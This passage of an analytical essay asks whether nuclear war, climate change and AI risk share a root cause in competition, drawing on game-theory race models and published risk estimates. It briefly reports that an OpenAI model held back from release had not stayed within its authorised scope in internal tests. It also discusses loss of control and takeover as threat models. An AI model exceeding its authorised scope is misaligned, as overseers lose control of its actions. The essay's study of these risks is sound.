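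The default condition underlies the first three kinds, but it is so broad that it is almost a precondition. It was present during both the arms build-up of the 1970s and the deep cuts of the 1990s, so it can't by itself explain why the danger changed.

### Nuclear arming as a stag hunt

We can test whether the three risks are one game by writing down what each player gains. Suppose two governments must each decide whether to build nuclear weapons. These invented numbers show how much one of them values each result:

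| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Arm | 3 | 2 |

In a nuclear arms race between two states, both governments would prefer a world without the weapons, but each fears being the only one without them. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare.

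If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better only if p is above two-thirds. Two peaceful governments that each put the probability at 60% will both arm, and each will end up with 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had held back.

Inspections can change the result even if neither side becomes more trusting. Suppose they reveal cheating early enough for the deceived side to catch up, which raises its payoff from 0 to 1.5. Holding back is then better whenever p is above one-third, so the same two governments will both stay unarmed.

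None of this helps if a government would value being the only nuclear power at 5. It would then arm regardless of what it expected its rival to do. That game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming, although both would be better off if neither did.

The historical evidence doesn't settle which game the superpowers were playing. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy but wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. This disagreement looks like the mistrust in a stag hunt, but Stalin may have wanted a bomb anyway. Rivalry also doesn't explain everything about the Manhattan Project. Bostrom notes that many of its scientists joined because they feared a Nazi bomb but kept working after Germany's defeat.

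A technical change can also make rival states less inclined to use the weapons they own. Bostrom describes how, by the mid-1960s, both superpowers had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, especially on submarines. Neither side could expect to get away with striking first, so each had less reason to try it in a crisis, even though they remained bitter rivals.

### Emissions as a public-goods problem

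Trust is less useful for cutting emissions. Suppose a policy costs a country $10 billion and prevents $50 billion of harm worldwide. A country that would suffer 1% of that harm saves itself only $0.5 billion, so adopting the policy leaves it $9.5 billion worse off, whatever other countries do. If 100 such countries all adopted the policy, each would avoid $50 billion of harm and spend $10 billion. Economists call this a public-goods problem, because everyone enjoys the benefit whether or not they helped pay for it.

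Unlike the fish farms, countries vary greatly in size. A country that would suffer 20% of the harm saves itself 10 and so breaks even by acting alone. This is one reason a few large countries matter so much more than the rest.

The result also changes if clean technology cuts the cost from 10 to 0.4. Even the small country then gains by acting alone, so no treaty is necessary. Something similar has happened with solar power. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Rönn says that heavy German subsidies helped build the industry, China followed, and solar power is now cheaper than fossil fuels in most places. Competition between manufacturers pushed the price down further, so in this case it reduces the danger. Governments that don't want to wait for cheaper technology can charge for emissions. In the example, a trade penalty of more than 9.5 on countries that refuse to act would also persuade them.

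### AI as a race in which caution costs speed

According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), teams developing AI might neglect safety to beat a competitor even if they understood the danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model of such a race by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster.

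A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it doesn't care who wins.

Suppose the leading team is ahead in capability by Δ and chooses safety level s. The second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so cutting corners to win is worth at most about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team will therefore stay behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and that is as careful as the leader can afford to be. The chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e, or zero if Δ is larger than e:

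| Leader's advantage (Δ) | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The race is safer when the leader is further ahead and when hostility between teams, e, is lower. A windfall clause, in which companies promise to share enormous profits, would lower e by making it less bad to lose. More teams usually mean a smaller lead. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1 and e is 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, but most of those are too far behind to affect the leaders' choices.

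The model is exaggerated in some ways, since a real company can't directly set its chance of disaster, but an experiment supports one of its main ideas. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simple race game in which the unsafe option was faster. Players who had fallen behind chose it more often, and players also responded to what their opponents had just done. We can't infer from a laboratory game how a company with billions of dollars at stake would behave, but the results suggest that the pressure comes partly from people's position in the race and not only from their taste for risk.

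The effect of openness is less clear. Armstrong and his co-authors find that the danger can rise when teams know each other's capabilities, because teams that know they are behind take more risks. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The results are compatible, since secrecy might reduce risk-taking in a single race but also stop anyone from checking an agreement. In the newer model, firms race for ever if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high, so convincing them of the danger could be as useful as restraining them.

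The risk of being found out can also give companies a reason to be careful. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the chance that customers abandon a company after discovering that it ignored safety. Suppose two companies divide a prize of 100 in proportion to their speed, safety costs 10, and cutting corners doubles a company's speed. Two careful companies get 40 each. A company that cuts corners against a careful rival gets 67 if it isn't found out and nothing if it is, so its expected gain falls below 40 once the chance of being found out is above 40%. The threat of losing customers can deter companies from risking faults that show up in time, but not from risking a catastrophe that leaves no customers alive.

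Models of this kind also differ in who gets hurt. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a setback harms only the participant who ignored the precautions, which gives participants some reason to take them. That assumption suits a faulty product, but an AI system that escaped human control would harm careful companies too.

### Are they one game?

All three games have something in common, since people who each do what is best for themselves can end up with a result that is worse for all of them. But the games differ in what would change that result:

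| | Nuclear arming | Emissions | AI race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | A few governments | Billions of people and nearly 200 governments | A few companies and governments |
| Does trust solve it? | Often, in a stag hunt | Rarely, because free-riding still pays | Only if winning matters less than safety |
| What changes the outcome | Inspections and weapons that survive an attack | Cheap clean energy and charges on emissions | Larger leads, less enmity and a good chance of detection |

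To call competition the root cause, we would have to show that removing it would greatly reduce all three risks. Nuclear arsenals would lose most of their purpose if states had no rivals. AI companies without rivals could take more time, which would probably help a great deal, but they could still face the hidden danger Bostrom describes.

Climate change is the hardest case for the thesis, because people would want cheap energy even if states had no rivals. A world government could impose a carbon tax everywhere, but it might choose not to.

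Competition is still a better candidate for a common cause than human nature or unchecked power. It plays a part in all three risks, and its intensity varies, which partly answers Waltz's objection about constant causes. It also explains why careful people take risks they fear. Bostrom imagines that physicists in 1945 had found a 1% chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and that ruling it out would have taken ten more years. Even without any love of power, the project's leaders might have gone ahead because they feared that Hitler would not wait.

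### What AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its longstanding pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). This is strong evidence for the structural thesis because Anthropic has presented itself as the cautious company. The new policy closely matches the Armstrong model, in which a team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

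Events in the following months provided evidence against this view. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI companies to host outside evaluators, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

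A company willing to be careful if others are sounds like a player in a stag hunt. But the promise to admit evaluators was easy to make, because it doesn't oblige a company to slow down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

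In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The decision suggests that a company can leave the race at least briefly. But OpenAI already had a strong model on sale, and another failure after the summer's incidents would have been expensive. Its own interests therefore matched everyone else's, as they do in the theoretical model when the chance of detection is high.

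On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* identifies three obstacles to slowing down: companies care less about the future than about the present, they don't bear all the harm of a disaster, and they want to beat their rivals. Auditors might make companies bear more of the harm from their mistakes, but the accord does little about the other two obstacles.

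Google announced its next leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, the day after the signing, though it restricted access at first. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". California sued OpenAI in November. If the suit succeeds, it could give companies a financial reason for caution, which the accord does not provide.

Rivalry between countries is another obstacle. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. The two governments did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, a small step, but one we would not expect if the race were inescapable. So far in 2026, companies have shown that they can hold back for weeks or cancel a release when a danger becomes obvious, but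 not that they can agree on a slower pace and keep to it.

### Does rivalry always end in self-destruction?

Schmachtenberger argues that a civilisation that keeps its win-lose rivalries will destroy itself, however well it handles particular threats. This is a much stronger claim than that competition is dangerous.

The best counterexample is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined, countries have cut their use of these chemicals by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066. Companies kept competing throughout, and some makers of the old chemicals, such as DuPont, expected to profit from the replacements.

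The Montreal Protocol changed countries' incentives in ways that the climate example would suggest. It restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, and its fund paid poorer countries to switch away from the banned chemicals. When researchers detected illegal emissions of one of these chemicals, they traced most of them to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

Ozone was also an easier problem than climate change. An American government estimate from the time put the benefits to the United States at about $1.4 trillion even if it acted alone, against costs of $21 billion. The largest player therefore had good reason to act whatever other countries did. The Montreal Protocol shows that rivals can remove a serious global danger while remaining rivals, but it doesn't prove that we can solve climate change in the same way.

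Nuclear arms control is a more mixed success. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them all. The large cuts in American and Russian arsenals came partly from treaties with inspections. Nintil's view that the world was moving towards the cooperative outcome in arms races now looks too hopeful. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026, and the remaining weapons could still kill billions.

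Schmachtenberger can accept all of this. Civilization Emerging says that humanity may be able to slow the risks one at a time, but that they remain inevitable while the generator functions are in place. Since he gives no date, no number of successes could prove him wrong. But whether self-destruction is inevitable depends on how the yearly risk changes. If it stays at 1%, the chance of surviving a century is 37%, and the chance of surviving forever is zero. If it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, the chance of never destroying ourselves is about 90%, even though the risk never reaches zero.

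His conclusion therefore depends on the risk not falling quickly enough. He expects this because he thinks new technologies keep adding dangers. That could be true, and AI is an obvious example. But it is a forecast about technology and our response to it, and it doesn't follow from rivalry alone.

The host of The Jim Rutt Show suggested a less drastic response to Schmachtenberger, in which governments would charge businesses for the damage they do and stop money from controlling politics. Schmachtenberger replied that this could not work even in principle, having argued earlier that those who profit from harm will use their wealth to weaken the laws against it. Companies often do this, but they don't always succeed. The European Union has charged power stations and factories for carbon dioxide through its carbon market since 2005, and the emissions it covers have roughly halved, despite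 years of lobbying. This is enough to show that Schmachtenberger's claim is too strong, though it doesn't show that governments can control every future technology.

### Capitalism as the source of the competition

Some critics of the term "polycrisis" trace the crises to capitalism. Farwa Sial, a development economist, objects in *Whose Polycrisis?* (2023) that the word hides the role of capitalism behind a list of separate crises. The philosopher Nancy Fraser makes the fullest case in *Cannibal Capitalism* (2022). She argues that businesses depend on things they don't pay to replace, such as a stable climate, unpaid care for children, functioning governments, and wealth taken from poorer peoples. In her account, businesses must keep growing to survive, so they use these things up and cause several crises that look unrelated.

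Competition accounts well for much of climate change. A coal company that stopped mining because it was concerned about the future would lose its customers to a competitor. Competition also fits the AI race, in which companies need enormous investments and investors want returns. Rönn gives the example of OpenAI in 2023, when the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, and he returned within days. On this view, even governments have to protect growth, because they depend on taxes and jobs.

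Nuclear weapons fit the theory badly. Governments built them, and the largest arsenal belonged to the Soviet Union, which had no private arms industry. It had about 40,000 warheads in 1986, compared with an American peak of about 31,000. Soviet emissions are also a problem for the theory. In the late 1980s the country produced roughly 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, compared with about 10 in Britain, although its people were much poorer. Soviet factory managers had to meet production targets and had little reason to save fuel.

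In *From Climate Crisis to Polycrisis*, Heinberg calls the combination of capitalism and fossil fuels a "risk/crisis generating machine" and says that even noncapitalist countries had to maximise growth or fall behind. There is some support for this, since Soviet leaders were openly trying to catch up with the West. But if the pressure to grow came from fear of a stronger rival, then its source was rivalry between states, and the Soviet Union put the same pressure on the United States. States competed in this way long before capitalism. Schmookler's examples include peoples with iron or horses who overcame those without them.

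Others reply that the Soviet Union was itself capitalist, with the state as a single giant employer. Socialists have made serious arguments for this description, but it weakens the theory considerably, because if a country without private owners or competing firms still counts as capitalist, it is hard to say what abolishing capitalism would change.

Heinberg also traces the crises to fossil fuels, which he links to nuclear weapons by pointing out that fuel-powered machines mine the uranium. That makes fossil fuels a precondition of the weapons but does not explain why anyone wanted them.

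Capitalist countries also vary a great deal. Britain has cut its emissions by about half since 1990 without giving up private ownership. Some factories moved abroad, but much of the reduction came from closing coal-fired power stations. A defender of Fraser's view could answer that Britain's emissions are still far from zero and the world's total has kept rising, which is a fair reason to doubt that markets will solve the problem unaided. But taxes and rules have changed what is profitable before, so a government can weaken the pressure Fraser describes without replacing the economic system.

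## The case for analysing each risk separately

Even if competition or unchecked power contributes to all three risks, a measure that reduces one may do nothing for the others. Supporters of analysing each risk separately start from practical differences like this.

### The argument

The case has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nuclear war, climate change and AI differ in how they do harm, who causes it, how fast it comes, whether people can undo it, what evidence we have and which remedies exist.
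2. Good estimates and effective remedies depend on those details.
3. Therefore each risk needs its own analysis.

A recent warning from biology supports the second premise. In 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to research on mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that they feared the bacteria would resist predators and bypass the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Discovering this danger required knowledge of how immune systems recognise molecules, which studying rivalry between states could not have provided. The remedy, not making the bacteria, came from the same knowledge.

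Analysing each risk separately doesn't settle whether they share a root cause. Someone who blames all three on competition can still want a good model of the smoke from cities burning after a nuclear strike. The case for separate analysis conflicts with the one-cause thesis only if we assume that different hazards must have different causes, and that doesn't follow from the hazards being different.

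### How the three risks differ

| | Nuclear war | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Blast and fire, then smoke that ruins harvests | Greenhouse gases trap heat | Misuse, loss of control, or a gradual loss of human influence |
| Actors | Leaders and officers of nine states | Billions of people, with firms and governments | A few leading developers and a great many users |
| Speed | Hours, then years of cold | Decades to centuries | Unknown, from days to decades |
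| Reversibility | The cold fades over roughly a decade | Warming lasts for centuries, and some tipping points are irreversible | Easy while people keep control, perhaps impossible afterwards |
| Evidence | Two wartime bombings, weapons tests, false alarms, climate models | Long records of temperature, past climates, well-tested models | Recent incidents, experiments, little rigorous modelling |
| Main remedies | Fewer weapons, calmer relations, reliable warning systems | Clean energy, charges on emissions, adaptation | Safety testing, human oversight, limits on development |

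The table does not show one difference that matters a great deal to governments. A nuclear warhead has a single purpose, but AI is a general-purpose "enabling" technology, as the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) puts it. Inspectors can identify and count missile silos, but they cannot tell how a data centre will be used by looking at its chips, because the same chips could design medicines and, later that day, attack a power grid.

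The AI column also covers more than one hazard. A gradual loss of human influence, spread over thousands of organisations and many years, is more like climate change than a sudden takeover. Applied strictly, the argument for separating AI from nuclear war also supports splitting AI into several risks and separating nuclear false alarms from deliberate attacks. It is sensible to stop dividing risks when the parts no longer need different evidence or remedies.

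### Ord's estimates

The best-known example of the method is Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. He took the hazards one at a time and gave his own probability that each would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. His main figures were:

| Source of risk | Estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
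| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| All sources together | 1 in 6 | 17% |

These are informed judgements, and Ord warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. They also cover only catastrophes from which humanity never recovers. A nuclear war that killed 5 billion people would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt. The 1 in 1,000 is his estimate of the chance that nuclear war causes such a permanent catastrophe, and he puts the probability of nuclear war itself much higher.

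In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote *The Precipice* and that the risk from nuclear war had risen. For AI he saw changes in both directions. He revised climate risk down because the highest emissions scenarios had become less likely and climate scientists had narrowed the range for climate sensitivity. He revised nuclear risk up mainly because of the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. Analysing each risk separately works well here because he could base each revision on evidence about that particular hazard. An estimate of the danger from "unchecked power" would have been much harder to revise after a discovery about how carbon dioxide warms the air.

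### Other estimates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, asked experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions, to forecast disasters up to 2100. The median answers were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that hazard |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people | 2.1% | 12% |
| Nuclear war kills more than 10% of people | 4% | 8% |
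| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.07% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters consider nuclear war more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI more likely to kill everyone. Which risk is bigger therefore depends on the outcome being considered, even within one group's forecasts.

The disagreement over AI remains. The institute checked the short-term forecasts against events in 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. But the most accurate participants' views about catastrophe did not differ noticeably from the others', so we can't use short-term accuracy to decide whom to believe.

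Estimates from 2025 for the three risks measure different things, so they are a poor basis for ranking them. Amodei put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, but that outcome is vague. In an Atlantic Council survey of strategists, 48% expected someone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years, which could mean a single bomb. The United Nations Environment Programme expected 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, which is a central forecast, not the probability of a disaster. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

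Natural risks allow firmer estimates because they have a long history. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a calculation, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that puts the chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. Nobody can make the same calculation for AI or nuclear weapons, because their record is far too short.

### The RAND assessment

A commentator in Breaking Defense (2022) complained that each American agency had handled its own threats with its own priorities, money and sense of urgency. Before 2022 no one had assessed those threats together. Congress then passed a law requiring the homeland security secretary and the head of the federal disaster agency to coordinate an assessment, and they turned to RAND, a research institute that often works for the government. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes the law's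 definition of existential risk, which covers only human extinction, not the other permanent losses that Ord counts.

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, gave six hazards to separate groups of specialists: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Their findings on the three risks differ in kind as well as in size:

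- **Nuclear war** could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly. Published estimates of its probability this century run from negligible to more than 80%.
- **Climate change** will probably reach 2°C, which they consider catastrophic for some regions but not for the world. They put the chance of more than 4°C below 1%.
- **AI** could make other catastrophes worse, destabilise governments and economies, and leave humans without power. They call its likelihood "deeply uncertain".

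The climate figure covers only the next 30 years, the period Congress asked about. It may seem low because a doubling of carbon dioxide has about a one-in-six chance of eventually causing more than 4°C of warming, but the full warming would take centuries. The range for nuclear war is too wide to be of much use as an estimate.

Willis and colleagues chose not to emphasise probabilities. The evidence for many of them is poor, and they argue that the hazards come from such different processes that ranking them by probability times harm would hide more than it revealed. Instead, they traced each hazard from its origin to its effects and looked for points where people could intervene. For nuclear war, governments can reduce tensions and arsenals, shoot down missiles, build shelters, and store food for the survivors. An official can use such a list without knowing whether the chance of war is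 2% or 20%, but she can't tell from it how much to spend.

The same exercise exposed a weakness in the method. Under "response and recovery" for AI, Willis and colleagues entered "not applicable", because nobody knows what form an AI catastrophe would take. But if an AI system shut down power grids or helped someone release a pathogen, people would need food, medicine and working communications, much as they would after a war. The specialists on nuclear war had already listed two of these needs. Someone looking for remedies that work across several hazards would probably have filled in that entry.

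At the end, the team did consider the hazards together, and concluded that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade, though it could not say by how much for AI. It named four factors behind the changes: technology, the maturity of global governance, failures of human development, and interactions among the hazards. Among other steps, it recommended more research, international cooperation, and plans that would work in many scenarios. Analysts who begin with separate hazards can therefore still find common factors. But Willis and colleagues did not measure how much each factor contributes, so we can't tell from their list whether any of the four comes close to being a root cause.

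### Separate chapters and a joint conclusion

The Global Challenges Foundation organised its 2026 report similarly, with specialists writing a separate chapter on each hazard. In a joint conclusion, three of the foundation's staff find the same underlying problems in most of the chapters: ineffective governance, weak accountability and poor coordination between countries. They call for institutions that work across different risks, stronger international law, and more influence for poorer countries.

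The response to the asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how well separate analysis can work. A telescope in Chile detected it in December 2024, and it had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Astronomers around the world sent in observations, and three centres calculated the odds independently. In late January 2025 the chance was 1.3%, above the 1% threshold for an international warning, so the United Nations space office notified every member state for the first time. The chance peaked at 3.1%, and by 24 February better observations had brought it down to 0.004%. Twenty space agencies were ready to advise on deflecting the asteroid if the chance had stayed high, and NASA had already shown in 2022 that a spacecraft can change an asteroid's orbit.

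All of this happened in the same international system that the joint conclusion describes as fragmented and gridlocked, so weak governance can't fully explain why some risks go unmanaged. The nature of the hazard matters too. An asteroid threat differs from emissions in three ways: nobody profits from it, telescopes can settle disagreements about it within weeks, and a handful of space agencies could carry out the remedy.

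The foundation's staff draw a different lesson. They point out that no comparable procedure exists for a collapse of the Atlantic's main system of currents, which they consider far more likely than an asteroid impact. They are right that an agreed threshold would help governments decide when to act. But there is no way to restore the currents comparable to deflecting an asteroid with a spacecraft, so governments would still have to do the slow work of cutting emissions.

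### How separate estimates can allow for shared causes

Ord treated his hazards as connected. He borrowed the idea of a risk factor from medicine, where doctors ask how much disease would disappear if nobody smoked. He similarly asked how much his estimate of total existential risk would fall if he learned that the great powers would not go to war this century, and guessed that it would fall by about a tenth.

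A tenth of one in six is about 1.7 percentage points, roughly 17 times the risk that he assigned to nuclear war itself. Most of the effect must therefore come through other entries in his table, for example because frightened governments build new weapons or rush the development of AI. We can't add the 1.7 points to his total because they are already in it. The table divides the total by the direct cause of harm, and a risk factor can contribute to several of those causes.

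An estimate for one hazard accounts for all its causes, including any it shares with other hazards. Ord's 10% estimate for AI, for example, covers futures in which great powers race each other and futures in which they don't. Estimating hazards separately therefore doesn't assume that their causes are separate, unless we then combine the estimates as though the hazards were independent.

On Ord's estimates, a shared cause could barely change the total risk, because the risk from AI is so much larger than the other two. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% for AI and 0.1% each for nuclear war and climate change. If the nuclear and climate catastrophes could happen only alongside the AI catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 10%. If no two could happen together, it would be 10.2%.

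The experts' estimates for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity are closer together, at 12% for AI and 8% for nuclear war. The chance of at least one such catastrophe could then be anywhere from 12% to 20%. Narrowing that range requires studying how often the two would occur together, which separate analysis can't do by itself.

### The criticism in "Democratising Risk"

Kemp also co-wrote the best-known criticism of this kind of analysis. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that the study of existential risk relies on "simplistic, threat-based models" and has fallen behind fields such as disaster research and climate science.

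Disaster researchers consider who is exposed to a hazard and how vulnerable they are, as well as the hazard itself. A table with one row for each hazard would list the fall of Caracol under drought, and readers would have no reason to ask the political question of how warfare and inequality had divided the city.

Cremer and Kemp also object to the values behind the estimates. Bostrom's early definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach the highest possible level of technology. By that definition, a peaceful, fair society that lasted a billion years with little new technology would be an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They also say that wealthy donors support much of the field and that its ideas suit elites who help create the risks. In their view, this raises the "response risk", the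 danger that people do great harm in the name of preventing catastrophe. They want researchers to state their assumptions, use a wider range of methods, and let the public help decide which risks are acceptable.

Ord's figure for climate change is low partly because it measures the chance that humanity would lose its long-term potential. Someone who cares more about the next billion deaths than about the distant future could accept every fact in his book and still rank climate change far higher. Newspapers that reprint his table rarely explain that the estimates alone do not measure how important each risk is.

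The charge of neglecting vulnerability is true of the table but not of separate analysis in general. Researchers estimating famine after a nuclear war modelled the effects of trade stopping and of people sharing food, which are both matters of vulnerability and politics. Defenders can add that vulnerability often depends on the hazard. Large grain stores help a country prepare for a nuclear winter but don't help it detect a hidden goal in an AI system. *Hazards with escalation potential*, produced by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and three partners, offers a compromise by starting with hazards and then examining which vulnerabilities and exposures would turn each one into a global catastrophe.

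Public involvement suits some questions better than others. A citizens' assembly can judge whether the benefits of a new technology are worth a 1% chance of disaster, but it can't settle a physical question such as how high smoke will rise. Cremer and Kemp would probably accept this, since they want to keep the study of catastrophes separate from judgements about what makes them bad. If so, their proposal changes who sets priorities but leaves much of the technical work to specialists on each hazard.

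### Harm that belongs to no single hazard

Analysing each risk separately can miss catastrophes that two hazards cause together. Suppose a war alone would kill 6% of humanity and a worldwide harvest failure alone would kill 6%, but the two together would kill 15% because they would cut off both food and aid. The specialist on war and the specialist on harvests would each correctly report that their hazard falls short of the 10% threshold, so neither estimate would include the combined catastrophe.

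Such combinations may be the main risk of human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that pathogens would be most likely to end humanity in combination with other factors, and that a nuclear war would leave the survivors much less able to cope with anything else. He also passes on a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum about the 1 in 870,000 figure for natural extinction. Baum points out that our ancestors, who survived many volcanic eruptions, did not depend on electricity or imported food. *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*, from ALLFED, a charity that plans how to feed people after global disasters, goes further and suggests that a combination of threats may be the greatest threat.

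Analysing each risk separately can lead to counting the same harm twice. For example, a false alarm from an AI system in a missile-warning network could start a nuclear war, which could be counted under both AI risk and nuclear risk. In the foundation's 2026 report, the chapters on weapons and military AI both discuss AI in nuclear command. Denise Garcia, who wrote on AI, calls it the gravest risk in her field, while Wilfred Wan, who wrote on weapons, thinks the general mixing of nuclear and conventional forces is arguably more worrying.

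Suppose such a false alarm has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, other routes to nuclear war have 3%, and other AI catastrophes have 4%. Assume for simplicity that only one of these can happen, so the true total is 8%. If both specialists include the false alarm, they report 4% and 5%, which add up to 9%. If each leaves it to the other, the sum is 7%.

Analysts can avoid both errors by listing routes to catastrophe instead of hazards and counting each route once. But this still doesn't settle how much of the danger to attribute to AI. Removing AI would reduce the total by 5 points and removing nuclear weapons would reduce it by 4, even though the total is only 8. When a harm needs two causes, removing either one prevents it, so the shares attributed to each cause don't have to add up to 100%.

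Ord put unforeseen human-made risks at 1 in 30 and various others at 1 in 50, together about 27 times his figure for nuclear war and climate change combined. He was right to include them, because leaving them out would imply that we have already thought of everything. But nobody can study the mechanism of an unforeseen hazard, so only general measures, such as better institutions and food reserves, can help with a large part of his total. Critics of separate analysis recommend these same measures.

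### Which models can we test?

Defenders of separate analysis can reply that broader models are harder to test. In 2017 huge forest fires in British Columbia sent smoke into the lower stratosphere. Sunlight warmed the soot, and over two months the smoke rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres, much as models of nuclear winter would predict. The fires tested and supported this part of the models, though they did not show how much soot a burning city would produce.

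It is hard to imagine a similar test for the claim that civilisation has a single underlying fault. Even a model of six hazards has 30 possible effects to measure, because each hazard might affect the other five, and that is before we consider groups of three. A model of the Cascade Institute's 14 stresses has 182. With so many adjustable links and so few global catastrophes to learn from, a modeller could explain almost any history after the event.

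This is a good reason to trust a hazard model more than a grand theory, but not to ignore connections between the risks. Analysts who leave a link out of their model have in effect assumed it has no effect, which is also a guess. Willis and colleagues make a similar point when they warn against looking only where it is easiest to look.

The reply is also weakest for AI, the risk with the highest estimates. Climate models draw on decades of measurements, whereas Willis and colleagues found little evidence or rigorous modelling for AI. Researchers have begun to fill this gap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, maps the steps that could lead to a disaster. Until researchers can test more of those steps, an estimate like Ord's 1 in 10 depends on broad judgements about how developers will behave under pressure, which people who study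 competition or power may understand as well as people who study AI.

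## How the three risks affect one another

Nuclear war, climate change and AI risk could have separate origins and still worsen one another, just as an icy road and a drunk driver are much more likely to cause a crash together. Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues point out in *Global systemic risk* that researchers typically study these dangers separately, although one can worsen another. Someone who takes this view doesn't have to find a shared root cause, but does have to show how each link works and how strong it is. A link can also be stronger in one direction than the other. For example, warming might do more to cause a war than a war would do to cause warming.

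### Climate change and nuclear war

In *Existential Change*, Beard and Kemp (2024) prefer to ask how much climate change adds to the overall danger in a given kind of world. They think it is a mistake to ask whether it is an existential risk. Three degrees of warming might be manageable if countries cooperated and people trusted their institutions, but it could be catastrophic in a world at war, with factories mass-producing autonomous weapons.

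Researchers have mostly studied whether warming leads to fighting. In 2013 Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel combined 60 studies and found that unusually hot or wet conditions, which occur about one year in six, made conflict between groups roughly 14% more frequent. Halvard Buhaug and many colleagues replied that the studies measured such different things that their average meant little.

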